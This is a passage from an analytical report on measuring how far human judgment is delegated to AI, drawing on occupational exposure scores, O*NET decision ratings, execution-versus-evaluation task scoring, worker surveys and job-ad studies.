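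They did try rating stakes on a fourth axis, which they later dropped. It scored the consequences of getting a task wrong, from trivially recoverable to catastrophic or irreversible. The models agreed unanimously on 87% of its ratings after reading one another's reasoning, up from 52% before. Across 22 groups of occupations, the share of tasks in the top category correlated at 0.45 with deaths at work. This only partly supports the ratings, because deaths at work don't measure harm to others, such as a patient endangered by a nurse's mistake.

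Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga dropped the axis partly because high stakes could slow or speed up the adoption of AI, depending on whether AI makes fewer mistakes than people. The axis also mixed the severity of an error with its likelihood, and it added nothing to their predictions of exposure. Each of these objections is weaker against a stakes weight, which is meant to reflect how much a decision matters, regardless of how that affects adoption. But like any scale based on harm, the axis would miss decisions such as redrawing an electoral district.

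### The gap between capability and transfer

Capability can grow without anyone handing over a decision. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga put the limit of AI's reach in 2023 at procedural digital work, or 16.2% of labour time. That share rises to 40.2% for the same tasks, workers and hours solely because they assume AI can now handle contextual judgment.

The invented loan officer is a smaller example of the same thing. If a new model can check credit records, work out repayments and assess loans without added software, those three tasks move from E2 to E1 and β rises from 0.44 to 0.63, even if the bank has never bought the model and its officers still decide every loan themselves. If the bank instead forbade its officers to overrule its existing software, d for loan approvals would rise to 1 and β would stay at 0.44.

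A capability score also has a maximum. In March 2026, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga classified expert synthesis as beyond AI's reach, though they conceded that this was debatable. Counting it as within reach would bring the cognitive axis to practically 100% of labour time. After that, only changes in robotics, regulation or the jobs themselves could move the index. The cognitive axis would stay the same even if judgment passed from people to AI over the following twenty years.

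Saving time is also a poor sign of influence. Suppose a judge spends forty minutes deciding a sentence, then asks an AI for a recommendation, reads it for five minutes and adopts it. The task has become slower, so the rubric gives no reason to call it exposed, yet the AI may have settled the outcome. Before Mouchel and colleagues fitted their index to records of Claude use, it rated 159 of the 1,288 tasks in those records as unexposed, even though people had used Claude for them. They explain that people can use AI for a task without halving the time it takes. Their figures don't show whether Claude influenced any decisions in those cases.

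Some rubrics go further and score a task low because it needs human judgment. Mouchel and colleagues told their models to label a task E0 if the main constraint is "regulated sign off that must be done in person". An earlier index by Gao and Huang combined technical capability with business risk so that high risk rules out automation however capable the AI is. The scoring prompt in *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures* gives a task 0 out of 5 on its judgment and accountability dimension if the task requires heavy subjective judgment, ethical decisions or legally accountable sign-off. Eloundou and colleagues' definition of equal quality can also lower the score of such tasks. If a defendant would object to a sentence that a machine had written, a strict rater should call the task unexposed.

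These rules make sense for predicting where AI will save time, but they make delegated judgment almost impossible to detect. When a law requires a doctor's signature, the task's score stays low even after the doctor has stopped reading what she signs and the software is making the decision in practice.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga take almost the opposite approach to regulation and run into a similar problem. They ask whether a rule prevents a licensed professional from using AI to help with a task. Usually it doesn't, so they place 80.4% of labour time at the two lowest levels of restriction. In their example, a doctor who uses AI to interpret a scan still makes the diagnosis. That is true legally, and it is a sensible assumption for estimating how much time AI could save. Whether it is true in practice depends on what the doctor does when she disagrees with the AI, which the ratings don't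 measure.

They also suggest that legal pressure could one day favour AI. Company directors have a duty to make informed decisions, so a board that refused to consult an AI with a better record than its chief executive might breach that duty. If courts agreed, directors would keep their formal authority but have a strong legal reason to follow the AI's advice.

### The case for exposure scores

Despite these limits, exposure scores can still help track delegated judgment. Organisations mostly hand decisions to AI when they think it can make them reasonably well, so a task that AI has only recently become able to do is a good place to look for new delegation. Exposure scores can identify such tasks before anyone has adopted AI for them. Records of use, including those behind observed exposure, show adoption only after it has begun, and often only on one company's platform.

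Scores for judgment would make the search more precise. *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures* leaves judgment out of its headline measures, so exposure and judgment can be compared. Insurance underwriters, who decide whom to insure and on what terms, rank 13th of 923 occupations for how well an AI agent could do their work on a computer. They also have the highest judgment requirement of the top twenty occupations. That combination is worth investigating, though it doesn't show that underwriters have delegated any judgment to AI.

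The judgment ratings are less stable than the rest. When the researchers reworded the prompt and rescored 100 tasks, the old and new judgment scores had a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.78 to 0.91 for the other four dimensions. Rewording the prompt could therefore noticeably change a ranking of occupations by judgment.

Exposure scores also cover the whole economy on one scale, and they have become cheap to produce. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga can rate all 23,850 items again for under $100. A researcher could rate each new release of O*NET twice, once assuming the abilities of a fixed older AI model and once assuming those of current models. Changes in the first set of scores would come mainly from changes in the listed tasks, and the gap between the two sets would show how far AI had advanced. This would work only if the same models did the rating each time. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga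 note that their comparison with 2023 cannot distinguish improvements in AI from improvements in the raters.

An institution can hand decisions to software that is bad at them, so exposure is not an upper limit on delegation. A welfare office might let a crude system reject claims because it is cheap, or because nobody checks. Researchers who used only exposure scores to choose where to measure d would miss that office, so they should also measure d in some places where the scores are low.

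## Can occupational databases separate judging from doing?

The hypothetical loan officer drafts advertisements and decides who gets a loan. Eloundou and colleagues' rubric adds the same amount to the job's exposure for each task. Anyone tracking delegated judgment has to separate these kinds of task before asking who makes the decisions. O*NET can help because its surveys include direct questions about decisions, and because researchers can sort its task statements into those that describe producing something and those that describe judging it.

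### What O*NET asks about decisions

O*NET rates occupations on 41 broad work activities, three of which come close to judgment. Making Decisions and Solving Problems is about choosing what to do. Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People is about how good something is, and Evaluating Information to Determine Compliance with Standards is about whether something follows the rules. Respondents rate how important each activity is to their job from 1 to 5, then rate the level "needed to perform your current job" on a seven-point scale with examples near the bottom, middle and top.

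Four other ratings describe the conditions people work under and ask about decisions more directly.

| Rating | Question | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to Make Decisions | "How much decision making freedom, without supervision, does the job offer?" | 4.09 |
| Frequency of Decision Making | How often does the worker have to make decisions that affect other people, or the organisation's money or reputation? | 3.79 |
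| Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results | What results do the worker's decisions usually have for other people, or for the employer's reputation or money? | 3.78 |
| Consequence of Error | How bad are the results, as a rule, when someone in the job makes a mistake that is hard to correct? | 3.03 |

The averages cover 894 occupations and come from four pages on Singulariki, a website that republishes O*NET data: *Freedom to Make Decisions*, *Frequency of Decision Making*, *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results* and *Consequence of Error*. A fifth page, *Making Decisions and Solving Problems*, gives that activity an average importance of 3.99, higher than almost all other activities. The Canadian government defines its measures of error, freedom and frequency in nearly the same way in ESDC's *Work Context*, so researchers could make similar comparisons with Canadian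 data.

People who do a job or experts on it can fill in O*NET's questionnaires. The experts' form, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Appendix G OE Work Activities Questionnaire Sept 2021* (2021), takes about 25 minutes on average. Analysts also supply some ratings, and O*NET publishes separate statistics for those ratings. Updates to an occupation can be many years apart. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) had to drop occupations last updated before 2013 when they traced O*NET's ratings from 2011 to 2025 in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*.

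These ratings are better at detecting a loss of formal authority than a loss of real authority. Suppose a bank handed its lending decisions to software. If it forbade its loan officers to overrule the software, they would probably report less freedom at the next survey. But if the officers kept the right to overrule it and stopped using that right, an officer who signs whatever the software recommends could still honestly report a lot of freedom, because the question about freedom mentions supervision, which most people would take to mean a boss. She could also report making important decisions every day.

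Occupational databases may be more useful for weighting judgments by their stakes. O*NET's Consequence of Error and Impact of Decisions ratings cover part of what makes a judgment consequential, as do its ratings of responsibility for other workers' health and safety. But respondents rate Consequence of Error by imagining a mistake that is hard to correct, so the ratings don't show how often mistakes in that job are hard to correct. Impact of Decisions combines harm to other people with harm to the employer's image, so an advertising manager who could embarrass a brand might score as high as someone who could evict a family.

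The scales also have no natural units, so a score of 4 for consequence of error doesn't mean that a job is twice as consequential as one that scores 2. Averages can mislead too, since a score of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. Researchers could instead use the percentage of respondents who gave each answer, which O*NET's *Work Context* file includes along with sample sizes and confidence intervals.

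The bigger limitation is that each rating describes a whole occupation. Nurses may report that their mistakes are very serious, but the rating doesn't show whether they were thinking of drug doses or shift schedules. If AI takes over the scheduling, the stakes weight for nursing as a whole would greatly overstate the stakes of that change.

### Sorting tasks into execution and evaluation

Gan works with single tasks instead. Execution means producing a first output, such as a draft, a calculation or a repaired engine. Evaluation means judging whether an output is correct and fit for use. Gan also counts diagnosing, approving, prioritising and choosing as evaluation. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored all 19,265 task statements in O*NET's November 2021 release from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution. Each statement came without the job title, and the model scored the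 main mental act in it. Some examples from the scoring instructions follow, slightly shortened.

| Task | Routine? | Execution score |
|---|---|---|
| Enter patients' details into a record system | Yes | 95 |
| Perform complex, non-standard heart surgery | No | 90 |
| Inspect each weld against a specification | Yes | 12 |
| Screen loan applications against criteria and approve or deny them | Yes | 10 |
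| Decide which grant proposals to fund | No | 5 |

Inspecting welds would count as routine, like data entry, under Autor and colleagues' distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks, but Gan groups it with reviewing grant proposals because both end in a verdict. The two distinctions overlap only partly among white-collar occupations, where routineness accounts for about a fifth of the variation in execution scores.

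Gan scores an occupation by averaging its task scores, counting core tasks twice, and dividing by 100. The average execution share is 0.68 across all occupations and 0.62 across the 400 white-collar ones. By this measure, even white-collar work is mostly execution, at least as O*NET describes it.

In a separate run, the model also scored every statement for whether a frontier AI system with ordinary tools could do the task to a professional standard. Among white-collar occupations, the correlation between execution share and AI capability is −0.35, which means that AI tends to be able to do less of the work in jobs with more execution. Squaring the correlation shows that AI capability accounts for only about 12% of the variation in execution share.

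The correlation is negative, meaning that the white-collar jobs AI can do more of are, on average, slightly heavier on evaluation. If AI were good at producing things and bad at judging them, the correlation would be positive. Insurance underwriters, credit analysts, financial examiners and personal financial advisers all do a lot of evaluation and have high AI capability scores. Underwriters, for example, have an execution share of 0.30. Programmers and mathematicians have similar capability scores, but their work involves more execution.

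Individual tasks show the same mix. "Review manuscripts for publication in books and professional journals" scores 5 for execution and 82 for AI capability, while observing nurses and visiting patients to check on care scores 10 for execution and 5 for AI capability. A list of evaluation tasks with high capability scores would be much better for finding delegated judgment than a list of exposed tasks, because it would mostly exclude drafting and data entry.

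A measure of evaluation would include many trivial judgments. Checking finished work for spelling and grammar scores 10 for execution, the same as approving loans. A researcher would have to weight tasks by their stakes before treating evaluation as consequential judgment.

Execution can also contain judgment. Heart surgery scores 90, although a surgeon makes irreversible choices throughout the operation. Drafting is a less obvious case. Gan's instructions would count the loan officer's summary of an application as execution, but leaving out the applicant's new job could settle the decision before anyone makes it. The same goes for compiling a shortlist. Agenda control would therefore often be classified as execution, and a study of evaluation tasks alone would miss those cases.

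Gan's theory also assumes that some fraction of evaluation labour stays human however capable AI becomes, because people can't fully delegate certification, liability and responsibility for a judgment. A study of disempowerment would have to test this assumption. Even if it holds for labour, the remaining labour could consist of reading the AI's verdict and signing it. In that case, people would still be doing evaluation work but deciding little.

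### Would people sort the tasks the same way?

Gan checked the model's scores against those of four people, who each scored the same 200 randomly chosen statements without seeing the job titles, the model's scores or one another's answers. Two coders' scores for the same statement differed by 24 points on average. The coder most inclined to rate tasks as execution gave an average score of 74, and the least inclined gave 56.

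The intraclass correlation estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the tasks rather than from the coders. It would be 1 if the coders agreed on every task's score. For a single coder it was 0.48, so roughly half the variation came from differences between coders.

Averaging several coders cancels some of their quirks. If r is the figure for one coder, the figure for the average of k coders is

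k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.48 and k = 4, this gives about 0.79, which matches Gan's result. Reaching 0.9 would take about ten coders.

The model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the four-person average. That is close to the ceiling of about 0.89 (the square root of 0.79) for even a perfect measure, since the average is itself unreliable. Gan also left out each coder in turn and compared both that coder and the model with the average of the other three. The human coders' correlations with that average ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, and the model's from 0.75 to 0.81. The model is therefore a better guide than any one coder to what several people would say on average.

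This is good evidence that the score isn't peculiar to one model, but it doesn't show that each task has a correct score. Gan acknowledges this, noting that reasonable readers differ and that the study can't determine which of them is right. The wording of the task statements is probably part of the difficulty. "Coordinate" or "process" could mean carrying out someone else's decision or making one, and the coders had only one sentence per task to go on.

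Relying on other language models would have made the distinction between judging and doing look clearer than it is. Gan had two model coders score 500 statements, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99, compared with an average of 0.52 between pairs of human coders. Agreement among language models shows that a result is repeatable, but anyone who relied on it alone would conclude that almost every task is plainly judging or plainly doing, which the four human coders evidently didn't find.

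The disagreement probably matters less for a whole occupation than for a single task. An occupation's share averages about two dozen tasks, so many of the errors should cancel out, although Gan infers this and didn't test it directly. Someone tracking delegated judgment would often care about a single task, such as approving parole, and an error of 20 points could change how that task is classified.

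### What the scores add

O*NET's activity ratings already contain much of the information needed to separate judging from doing. Gan combined several of them, including those for evaluating compliance, judging qualities, inspecting and coaching, into one evaluation rating per occupation. As expected, occupations with high evaluation ratings tend to have low execution shares.

The combined rating also better predicted which white-collar occupations would grow between 2019 and 2025. In the fullest comparison, it accounted for an extra 5.8% of the differences in employment growth, and the execution share for an extra 1.1%. With fewer controls, the execution share added only 0.6%. Gan doesn't claim that the new score replaces the old ratings. The new score's advantage is that each task has one, alongside a capability score, and that anyone can apply the same instructions to other task lists.

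White-collar occupations with a higher execution share grew more slowly between 2022 and 2025, but they also did in earlier periods, so the recent trend alone is not good evidence that AI is replacing people who produce work and sparing people who judge it. The table shows how much more slowly an occupation grew if its execution share was 0.1 higher.

| Period | Slower growth, percentage points a year |
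|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 0.9 |
| 2016–2019 | 1.4 |
| 2019–2022 | 1.0 |
| 2022–2025 | 1.4 |

The pattern began a decade before ChatGPT, and Gan found no statistically detectable break after 2022. The test could have detected only a change nearly as large as the effect, so a modest acceleration is still possible. Most of the difference is also between broad families of jobs, such as between office support and health care or management. When Gan compared occupations within the same family over the six years from 2019, about four-fifths of the effect disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

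Other checks were just as inconclusive. Execution-heavy jobs had faster wage growth, which a simple fall in demand wouldn't explain. Gan compared the same occupation across industries that had adopted AI to different degrees, and found only weak and inconsistent signs that adoption mattered. The most suggestive result came from grouping occupations by execution share and by how much people use Claude for the occupation's tasks. The group that was high on both shrank by 4.6% between 2022 and 2025, while the other three grew by between 3.4% and 6.9%. But Gan couldn't show that the combination had a larger effect than the sum of the two factors' separate effects.

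Even if the results were cleaner, they would be hard to interpret as evidence about disempowerment. If the number of underwriters rises, more people have jobs that consist of judging insurance applications, but counting underwriters cannot show whether they or their software decide those applications.

### Has the work changed, or only failed to change on paper?

Gan also scored the May 2026 release of O*NET, and the occupations' execution shares correlated at 0.996 with those from November 2021. This is reassuring for Gan's purposes, because it means that revisions to the task descriptions don't drive the results. But it is worrying for anyone who hoped to use these shares to track judgment moving from people to AI. An indicator has to change when the thing it measures changes, and those four and a half years include the release of ChatGPT and the AI developments that followed.

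A correlation of 0.996 rules out large changes scattered across many occupations. Execution shares have a standard deviation of 0.11, which is roughly how far a typical occupation lies from the average. If only eight of the 798 occupations had moved by 0.1 and the rest had stayed the same, the correlation would already have fallen to about 0.996. But a correlation is unaffected by any change that all occupations share. If every occupation had moved 0.1 towards evaluation, because AI now wrote the first drafts and people checked them, the correlation would still be 1. A researcher who wants to track such a shift should also compare the average scores.

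The stability may mean that jobs changed little, or that jobs changed and O*NET's task statements didn't. There is some indirect evidence that the statements change slowly. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a release downloaded in July 2025 that has 18,796 tasks, exactly as many as Gan scored in the May 2026 release. The current release has 42 more. The equal totals suggest that the statements weren't extensively rewritten, though they don't prove that the wording stayed the same.

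Even up-to-date task statements could fail to show the change, because "approve loans" describes both an officer who studies each file and one who signs what the software recommends.

The same problem affects the volume of work. Gan gives the example of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Reviewers wrote 4,764 reviews for it in 2019 and 75,859 in 2026. The number of reviews per paper has stayed near four since 2021, but their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers have become slightly less confident in their assessments. These changes don't show that AI settled any reviews, but they do show that evaluators' work can change a great deal while the phrase "review manuscripts" stays the same.

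A researcher can't tell which of these explanations is right from O*NET's data alone, but could narrow them down. O*NET updates occupations at different times, so the researcher could compare recently surveyed occupations with the rest. If only the recently surveyed ones had changed, the stability elsewhere would probably come from delayed updates. If neither group had changed, the researcher would still have to find out whether the survey questions could detect a change.

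O*NET's proficiency ratings do change over time. Cantarella and colleagues compared its ratings of abilities, skills and fields of knowledge, such as deductive reasoning or chemistry, in 2011 and 2025. For each one, they multiplied the level rating by the importance rating. They also measured each one's exposure to AI in two ways, from language models' results on 383 benchmarks and from the number of AI publications and news items related to it.

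Cantarella and colleagues found that the required proficiency rose more for the capabilities with more AI exposure. On the benchmark measure, which runs from 0 to 1, an extra 0.25 of exposure went with an extra rise of about half a percentage point. But when they added up all the capabilities in each occupation, an extra 0.25 of exposure went with a fall of about 3.5 percentage points, or 6.5 on the publication measure. They conclude that jobs are becoming narrower, with higher demands on a smaller set of capabilities.

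O*NET's Judgment and Decision Making skill belongs to a small group for which, on the publication measure, more AI exposure went with no increase in required proficiency or even a decrease. This would be an interesting early sign if it held up, but the benchmark measure didn't fully confirm it. The benchmark data also begin in 2023, while the changes in the ratings go back to 2011, so many of those changes must have happened before today's AI systems existed. The result for individual capabilities also weakens when importance is left out, and on the publication measure it disappears.

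The underlying ratings also have problems. When an occupation had no figure for 2011 or 2025, Cantarella and colleagues used the nearest available year, so some of their fourteen-year changes cover a much shorter period. They also note that some O*NET updates produce erratic scores, so they average the releases within each year to reduce the noise.

Even a clear fall in the rating would have more than one possible explanation. If loan officers needed less judgment in 2030 than in 2025, the bank might have given that judgment to software, moved it to head office or replaced it with a points table. The rating could also rise while officers lost authority. Spotting errors in an AI's recommendation may take more skill than assessing an application from scratch, even if the bank won't let officers act on the errors they find.

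### Weighting tasks by time

A list of evaluation tasks also doesn't show how much of people's work they make up. O*NET asks workers how often they do each task, and Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, turned the answers into shares of a job. They gave each answer a number of times per year, from 0 for "never" and 1 for the rarest category to 260 for "daily" and 2,080 for "hourly or more". The expected number of times a worker does a task is then

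μ = Σ w·p

where p is the share of workers who gave an answer and w is the number of times per year that goes with it. Dividing μ by the total for all the job's tasks gives the task's share.

Suppose that 20% of loan officers never approve loans, 50% do it daily and 30% do it hourly. Then μ, the average frequency, is 0.5 × 260 + 0.3 × 2,080, or 754 times a year. If their only other task were to revise the bank's lending rules once a year, that revision would make up 1/755 of the job, or about 0.13%.

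O*NET doesn't record how long a task takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi have to assume that every task in a job takes equally long each time it is done. When they instead assumed that nonroutine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, the original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new shares. With nonroutine tasks taking five times as long, the figure fell to 56%. They consider a ratio of more than ten to one unlikely. That seems reasonable for most pairs of tasks, but perhaps not for the decisions that matter most here, since a board might spend weeks on a takeover and a court might spend months on one case.

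Under these assumptions, work is fairly concentrated. The top three tasks account for about 31% of an average occupation and the top five for 46%. Across the sample, 850 tasks (a tenth of the total) make up 61% of all labour. This should make it easier to measure d, the share of decisions that AI settles, because a close study of several hundred tasks would cover most of what people do at work.

A measure based on time wouldn't necessarily cover most of what matters, because it would give almost no weight to the rare decisions on which much of an organisation's power depends. In the example, the yearly revision of the rules determines which loans the officers can approve all year, but it gets only 0.13% of the weight. Time shares are useful for describing how people spend their time at work, but they can't replace stakes weights.

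They also wouldn't change Gan's results much. When Gan weighted tasks by how often workers do them, the new scores for white-collar occupations correlated with the originals at 0.98 to 0.99.

### Asking workers what should stay human

Instead of inferring people's role from task descriptions, one could simply ask them. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 computer-based O*NET tasks in 104 occupations. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

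- H1: the AI handles the task on its own.
- H2: the AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI can't complete the task without human input.
- H5: the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

Workers chose a level for tasks they knew from their own jobs. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common choice was H3. Editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate what level was feasible with current technology. The experts put 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents.

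Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks, not much more than the 20% expected if both picked from the five levels at random. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary. The experts didn't agree closely among themselves either, with a score of 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Shao and colleagues treat the ratings as the level of human agency that workers desire. But the workers rated how much collaboration with an AI system "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is about getting good results. A worker could believe that AI would do a task well alone and still want the final say, but she could not express that in her rating.

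A person's involvement in a task can also differ from their authority over it. A nurse might spend her whole shift entering readings into a system that decides which patients to admit. The system can't function without her, so the task fits H5, but she makes none of the admission decisions. A bank's software might block suspicious payments on its own, which is H1, using a threshold that a person chose after weighing the harms. The scale would put the nurse's task furthest from full automation and the bank's closest to it, although people have kept more of the judgment at the bank.

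Finally, workers rarely control how their employers use AI. Editors may think their work needs constant human involvement, but a publisher can still buy a system that selects and cuts articles without them. The survey would record the same answer before and after the purchase.

The same caution applies to feelings of freedom. Ranjit and colleagues asked 202 workers about 171 tasks and found that the workers associated tasks more likely to be exposed to AI with more autonomy and creativity. The researchers then used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. If that is right, AI may come to affect work in which people feel they have a say. But people can feel free when choosing from a list someone else has narrowed, or constrained by rules they are entitled to change.

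Workers' preferences are more informative when combined with a measure of who decides. Kulveit and colleagues wanted a way to distinguish AI that helps people get what they want from AI that displaces them. If AI settled most of the outcomes in a task that workers thought needed close human involvement, that would suggest displacement. If it settled most of them in a task that workers were glad to be rid of, there would be less reason for concern, but still some. These surveys cover only the people who do the work, so they could show that a benefits officer is happy to leave claims to software, but not whether the claimants are.

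## What can job postings show about who decides?

Employers write new job ads every day, while O*NET can go years without surveying an occupation. If a bank took lending decisions away from its loan officers, its next ad for the job might not mention those decisions, long before a government survey could record the change. Ads also differ between firms, so researchers can compare ads from banks that have adopted AI with ads from banks that haven't.

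### How ads become data

Data companies run programs that copy job ads from the web. Lightcast, a common source for American studies, covers more than 220,000 websites, including job boards and companies' own career pages (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*). Revelio Labs links ads to LinkedIn profiles, so researchers can see whom a firm employs as well as whom it advertises for. Job sites such as Indeed and China's Zhaopin keep the ads posted on them, and Zhaopin also records who applied and who got a reply.

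The same text often appears in many ads, so the next step is to remove duplicates. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, collected 752.6 million ads from five Chinese sites and found only 116 million different descriptions among them. They analyse each description once but count every ad that carries it, because the same text posted in thirty cities represents thirty offers to job seekers. The decline they find in ads for AI-exposed occupations is about a third steeper if each description counts only once.

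Researchers then match ads to occupations, which is hard because job titles are messy ("Love to win—sales rep—five insurances"). Chen and colleagues asked six language models to recall the official code for each title, but the models got at least 80% wrong. Chen and colleagues instead matched each site's own job categories to official occupations and gave each ad its category's match.

The last step is to extract what the ad contains. Chen and colleagues had a language model pull short phrases from 2.31 million descriptions, merged phrases that meant the same thing, and searched all the ads for the merged phrases. "Maintain client relationships" alone covers 797 wordings. They separate 20,721 requirements, which candidates must meet, from 44,479 tasks, which the person hired will do. Many earlier studies used skill keywords that mix the two. The difference is important for studying judgment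 because "good problem-solver" describes a candidate, while "approve loans up to $50,000" describes a power that comes with the job.

### Deming's measure of decision-making

The main precedent for measuring judgment from job ads is Deming's *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job* (2021). Deming used classified ads from three American newspapers for 1960 to 2000, and online ads collected by Burning Glass Technologies (now part of Lightcast) for 2007 to 2019. He counted an ad as requiring decision-making if it contained terms such as "decision-making", "judgment", "diagnosing", "problem-solving", "prioritizing" or "goals". He weighted the ads to match the actual mix of occupations in each year.

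By this measure, the share of jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6% in 1960 to 34% in 2018, and nearly half of the increase came after 2007. Most of the overall increase happened within occupations. In the online ads, the share was 22% for jobs that required no experience and 50% for those that required five years. Occupations' scores correlated at 0.83 with O*NET's ratings of similar activities.

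Deming also has a model of why firms let workers decide anything. Workers can see things that the firm can't, such as how a customer is reacting to a sales pitch. In simplified notation, the firm's gain from employing a worker, before wages, is

θ·A + (1 − θ)·R − θ·L

where θ is the share of tasks left to the worker's discretion, A is what those tasks produce if the worker predicts perfectly, L is the loss from predicting badly, and R is what tasks with fixed instructions produce. Discretion pays if A − L is greater than R. Deming notes that a firm with more information than its workers would set θ to 0 and tell them what to do. Software that reads every customer's file could put a firm in that position. Its ads might still ask for problem-solvers, because θ describes what workers may decide and the keywords mostly describe what they should be good at.

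Keyword searches also count very different decisions as the same. In the Alliance for Decision Education and Burning Glass Institute's *Decision Skills in the Workforce* (2025), which uses a similarly broad definition, 68% of ads for computer and mathematical jobs listed decision skills, compared with 55% of ads for managers. A programmer who finds a bug has solved a problem, but a manager usually decides whether to release the product. Keyword searches miss some decisions too. According to the Alliance for Decision Education's *New Report Highlights Decision Skills as Essential to Career Success* (2025), demand for these skills is higher than the ads suggest because employers often take them for granted.

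Deming's figures are therefore good evidence that employers increasingly wanted people who could handle open-ended work, but weaker evidence that those people gained any power.

### Using ads to date AI adoption

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used job ads to identify firms adopting generative AI. They searched 198.8 million ads from 281,111 American firms for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", which left about 603,000 ads. They then used a language model to pick out 131,845 ads for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into a firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such ad by March 2025. The 10,433 adopters make up less than 4% of the firms but account for 16% of the employment.

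Junior employment at adopters and at other firms followed parallel paths from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and within six quarters was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Most of the fall came from slower hiring rather than people leaving. Senior employment did not diverge in this way.

The 9% figure counts a firm as an adopter from the start, even if its first integrator ad appeared in 2025. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead lined firms up by the date of that first ad, junior employment was 8% lower after eight quarters.

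Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, doubt that AI explains such patterns. They also find that junior ads fell more than senior ones in occupations exposed to AI, but the gap opened in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and differences in the occupations' exposure to remote work can account for it. They compare occupations, while Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms, so both results could be right. Hosseini and Lichtinger also control for industry trends that affect juniors and seniors differently. Still, about half of their adopters are in information or professional services, where remote work is common, and firms within an industry differ in how much they use remote work.

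Even if AI caused the whole decline, we could infer little from the employment figure about who now makes the judgments. A firm with fewer junior analysts might have given their decisions to AI or to senior staff, or the analysts might never have decided much.

Another part of the study is more informative because it looks at duties. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,013 ads from 1,000 firms to O*NET's task statements. For each occupation and seniority level at each firm, they compared how often a task appeared before and after ChatGPT's release:

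growth = 100 × 2 × (after − before) / (after + before)

A task that falls from 20% of ads to 10% has a growth of −67. In junior ads, each standard deviation of AI exposure lowered a task's growth by about four points more at adopters than at other firms. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks is 15 to 17 points. The estimate is only marginally significant, but senior ads show no similar decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger also looked for tasks moving from senior to junior ads and found no sign of it.

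So AI-exposed duties seem to be disappearing from junior ads at these firms. We don't know whether these are decision duties, because exposure scores don't separate deciding from drafting. Gan's execution scores appear to cover the same 19,265 tasks, so someone with the ads could rerun the comparison using those scores and see whether evaluation is disappearing too.

### Higher requirements in China

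Studies of Zhaopin's ads describe in more detail what employers want from candidates. 张, 于 and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.62 million job-applicant pairs from January 2021 to July 2025 in *人工智能大语言模型技术影响下的劳动力市场求职错配情况报告*, a report on job mismatch by Peking University and Zhaopin. After ChatGPT's release, ads in more exposed occupations listed more tasks and more skills, and the skills became more complex. For each standard deviation of exposure, a job attracted 11.3 more applications, while employers became less likely to reply positively. An earlier Zhaopin study, which Gan summarises, linked exposure to a shrinking share of vacancies and to higher requirements for education and experience.

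廖, 郭 and 赵 (2026) report similar results in *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响*, which compares listed companies' job ads in the year before and the year after Chinese language models came out. The companies raised their education and experience requirements and asked for more nonroutine cognitive work.

张 and colleagues suggest that AI has changed the work so that people need more skill to collaborate with it. That may be true, but a firm with many applicants can also ask for more without changing the job. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers raised requirements when workers were plentiful. A licence or a master's degree may help someone get hired without giving them more say in decisions.

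Longer task lists are somewhat better evidence that the work has changed. But recruiters can now write ads with language models, which readily produce long lists of duties. If recruiters for exposed occupations started doing this sooner than others, their ads would have become longer even if the jobs had stayed the same.

### Different jobs, or the same jobs with different duties?

The average ad can change because employers advertise different jobs or because they describe the same jobs differently. Judgment could leave a job that keeps its title, so a researcher tracking disempowerment needs to separate these changes. Wang and colleagues did this for AI exposure with 9.4 million American ads from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model extracted three to ten tasks from each ad, and another rated them with a version of Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. They then grouped the ads by occupation,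 industry and seniority. If w is a group's initial share of ads and e its initial exposure, then

change in average exposure = Σ Δw·e + Σ w·Δe + Σ Δw·Δe

Suppose half of all ads are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 0.2. Later, analysts make up 40% of ads and their exposure has fallen to 0.7, while nurses' exposure is unchanged. The average has dropped from 0.50 to 0.40. The shift from analyst to nurse ads accounts for −0.06, the analysts' changed duties for −0.05, and the overlap between these changes for +0.01.

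In the real data, average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, shifts in hiring account for 52% of the decline, changed duties account for 39.5%, and the interaction between the two accounts for the rest. In China, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that exposed tasks became rarer because employers advertised fewer of the jobs that contain them, while the task mix within surviving occupations stayed flat. The studies differ in country, period and method, so it is hard to say why they disagree.

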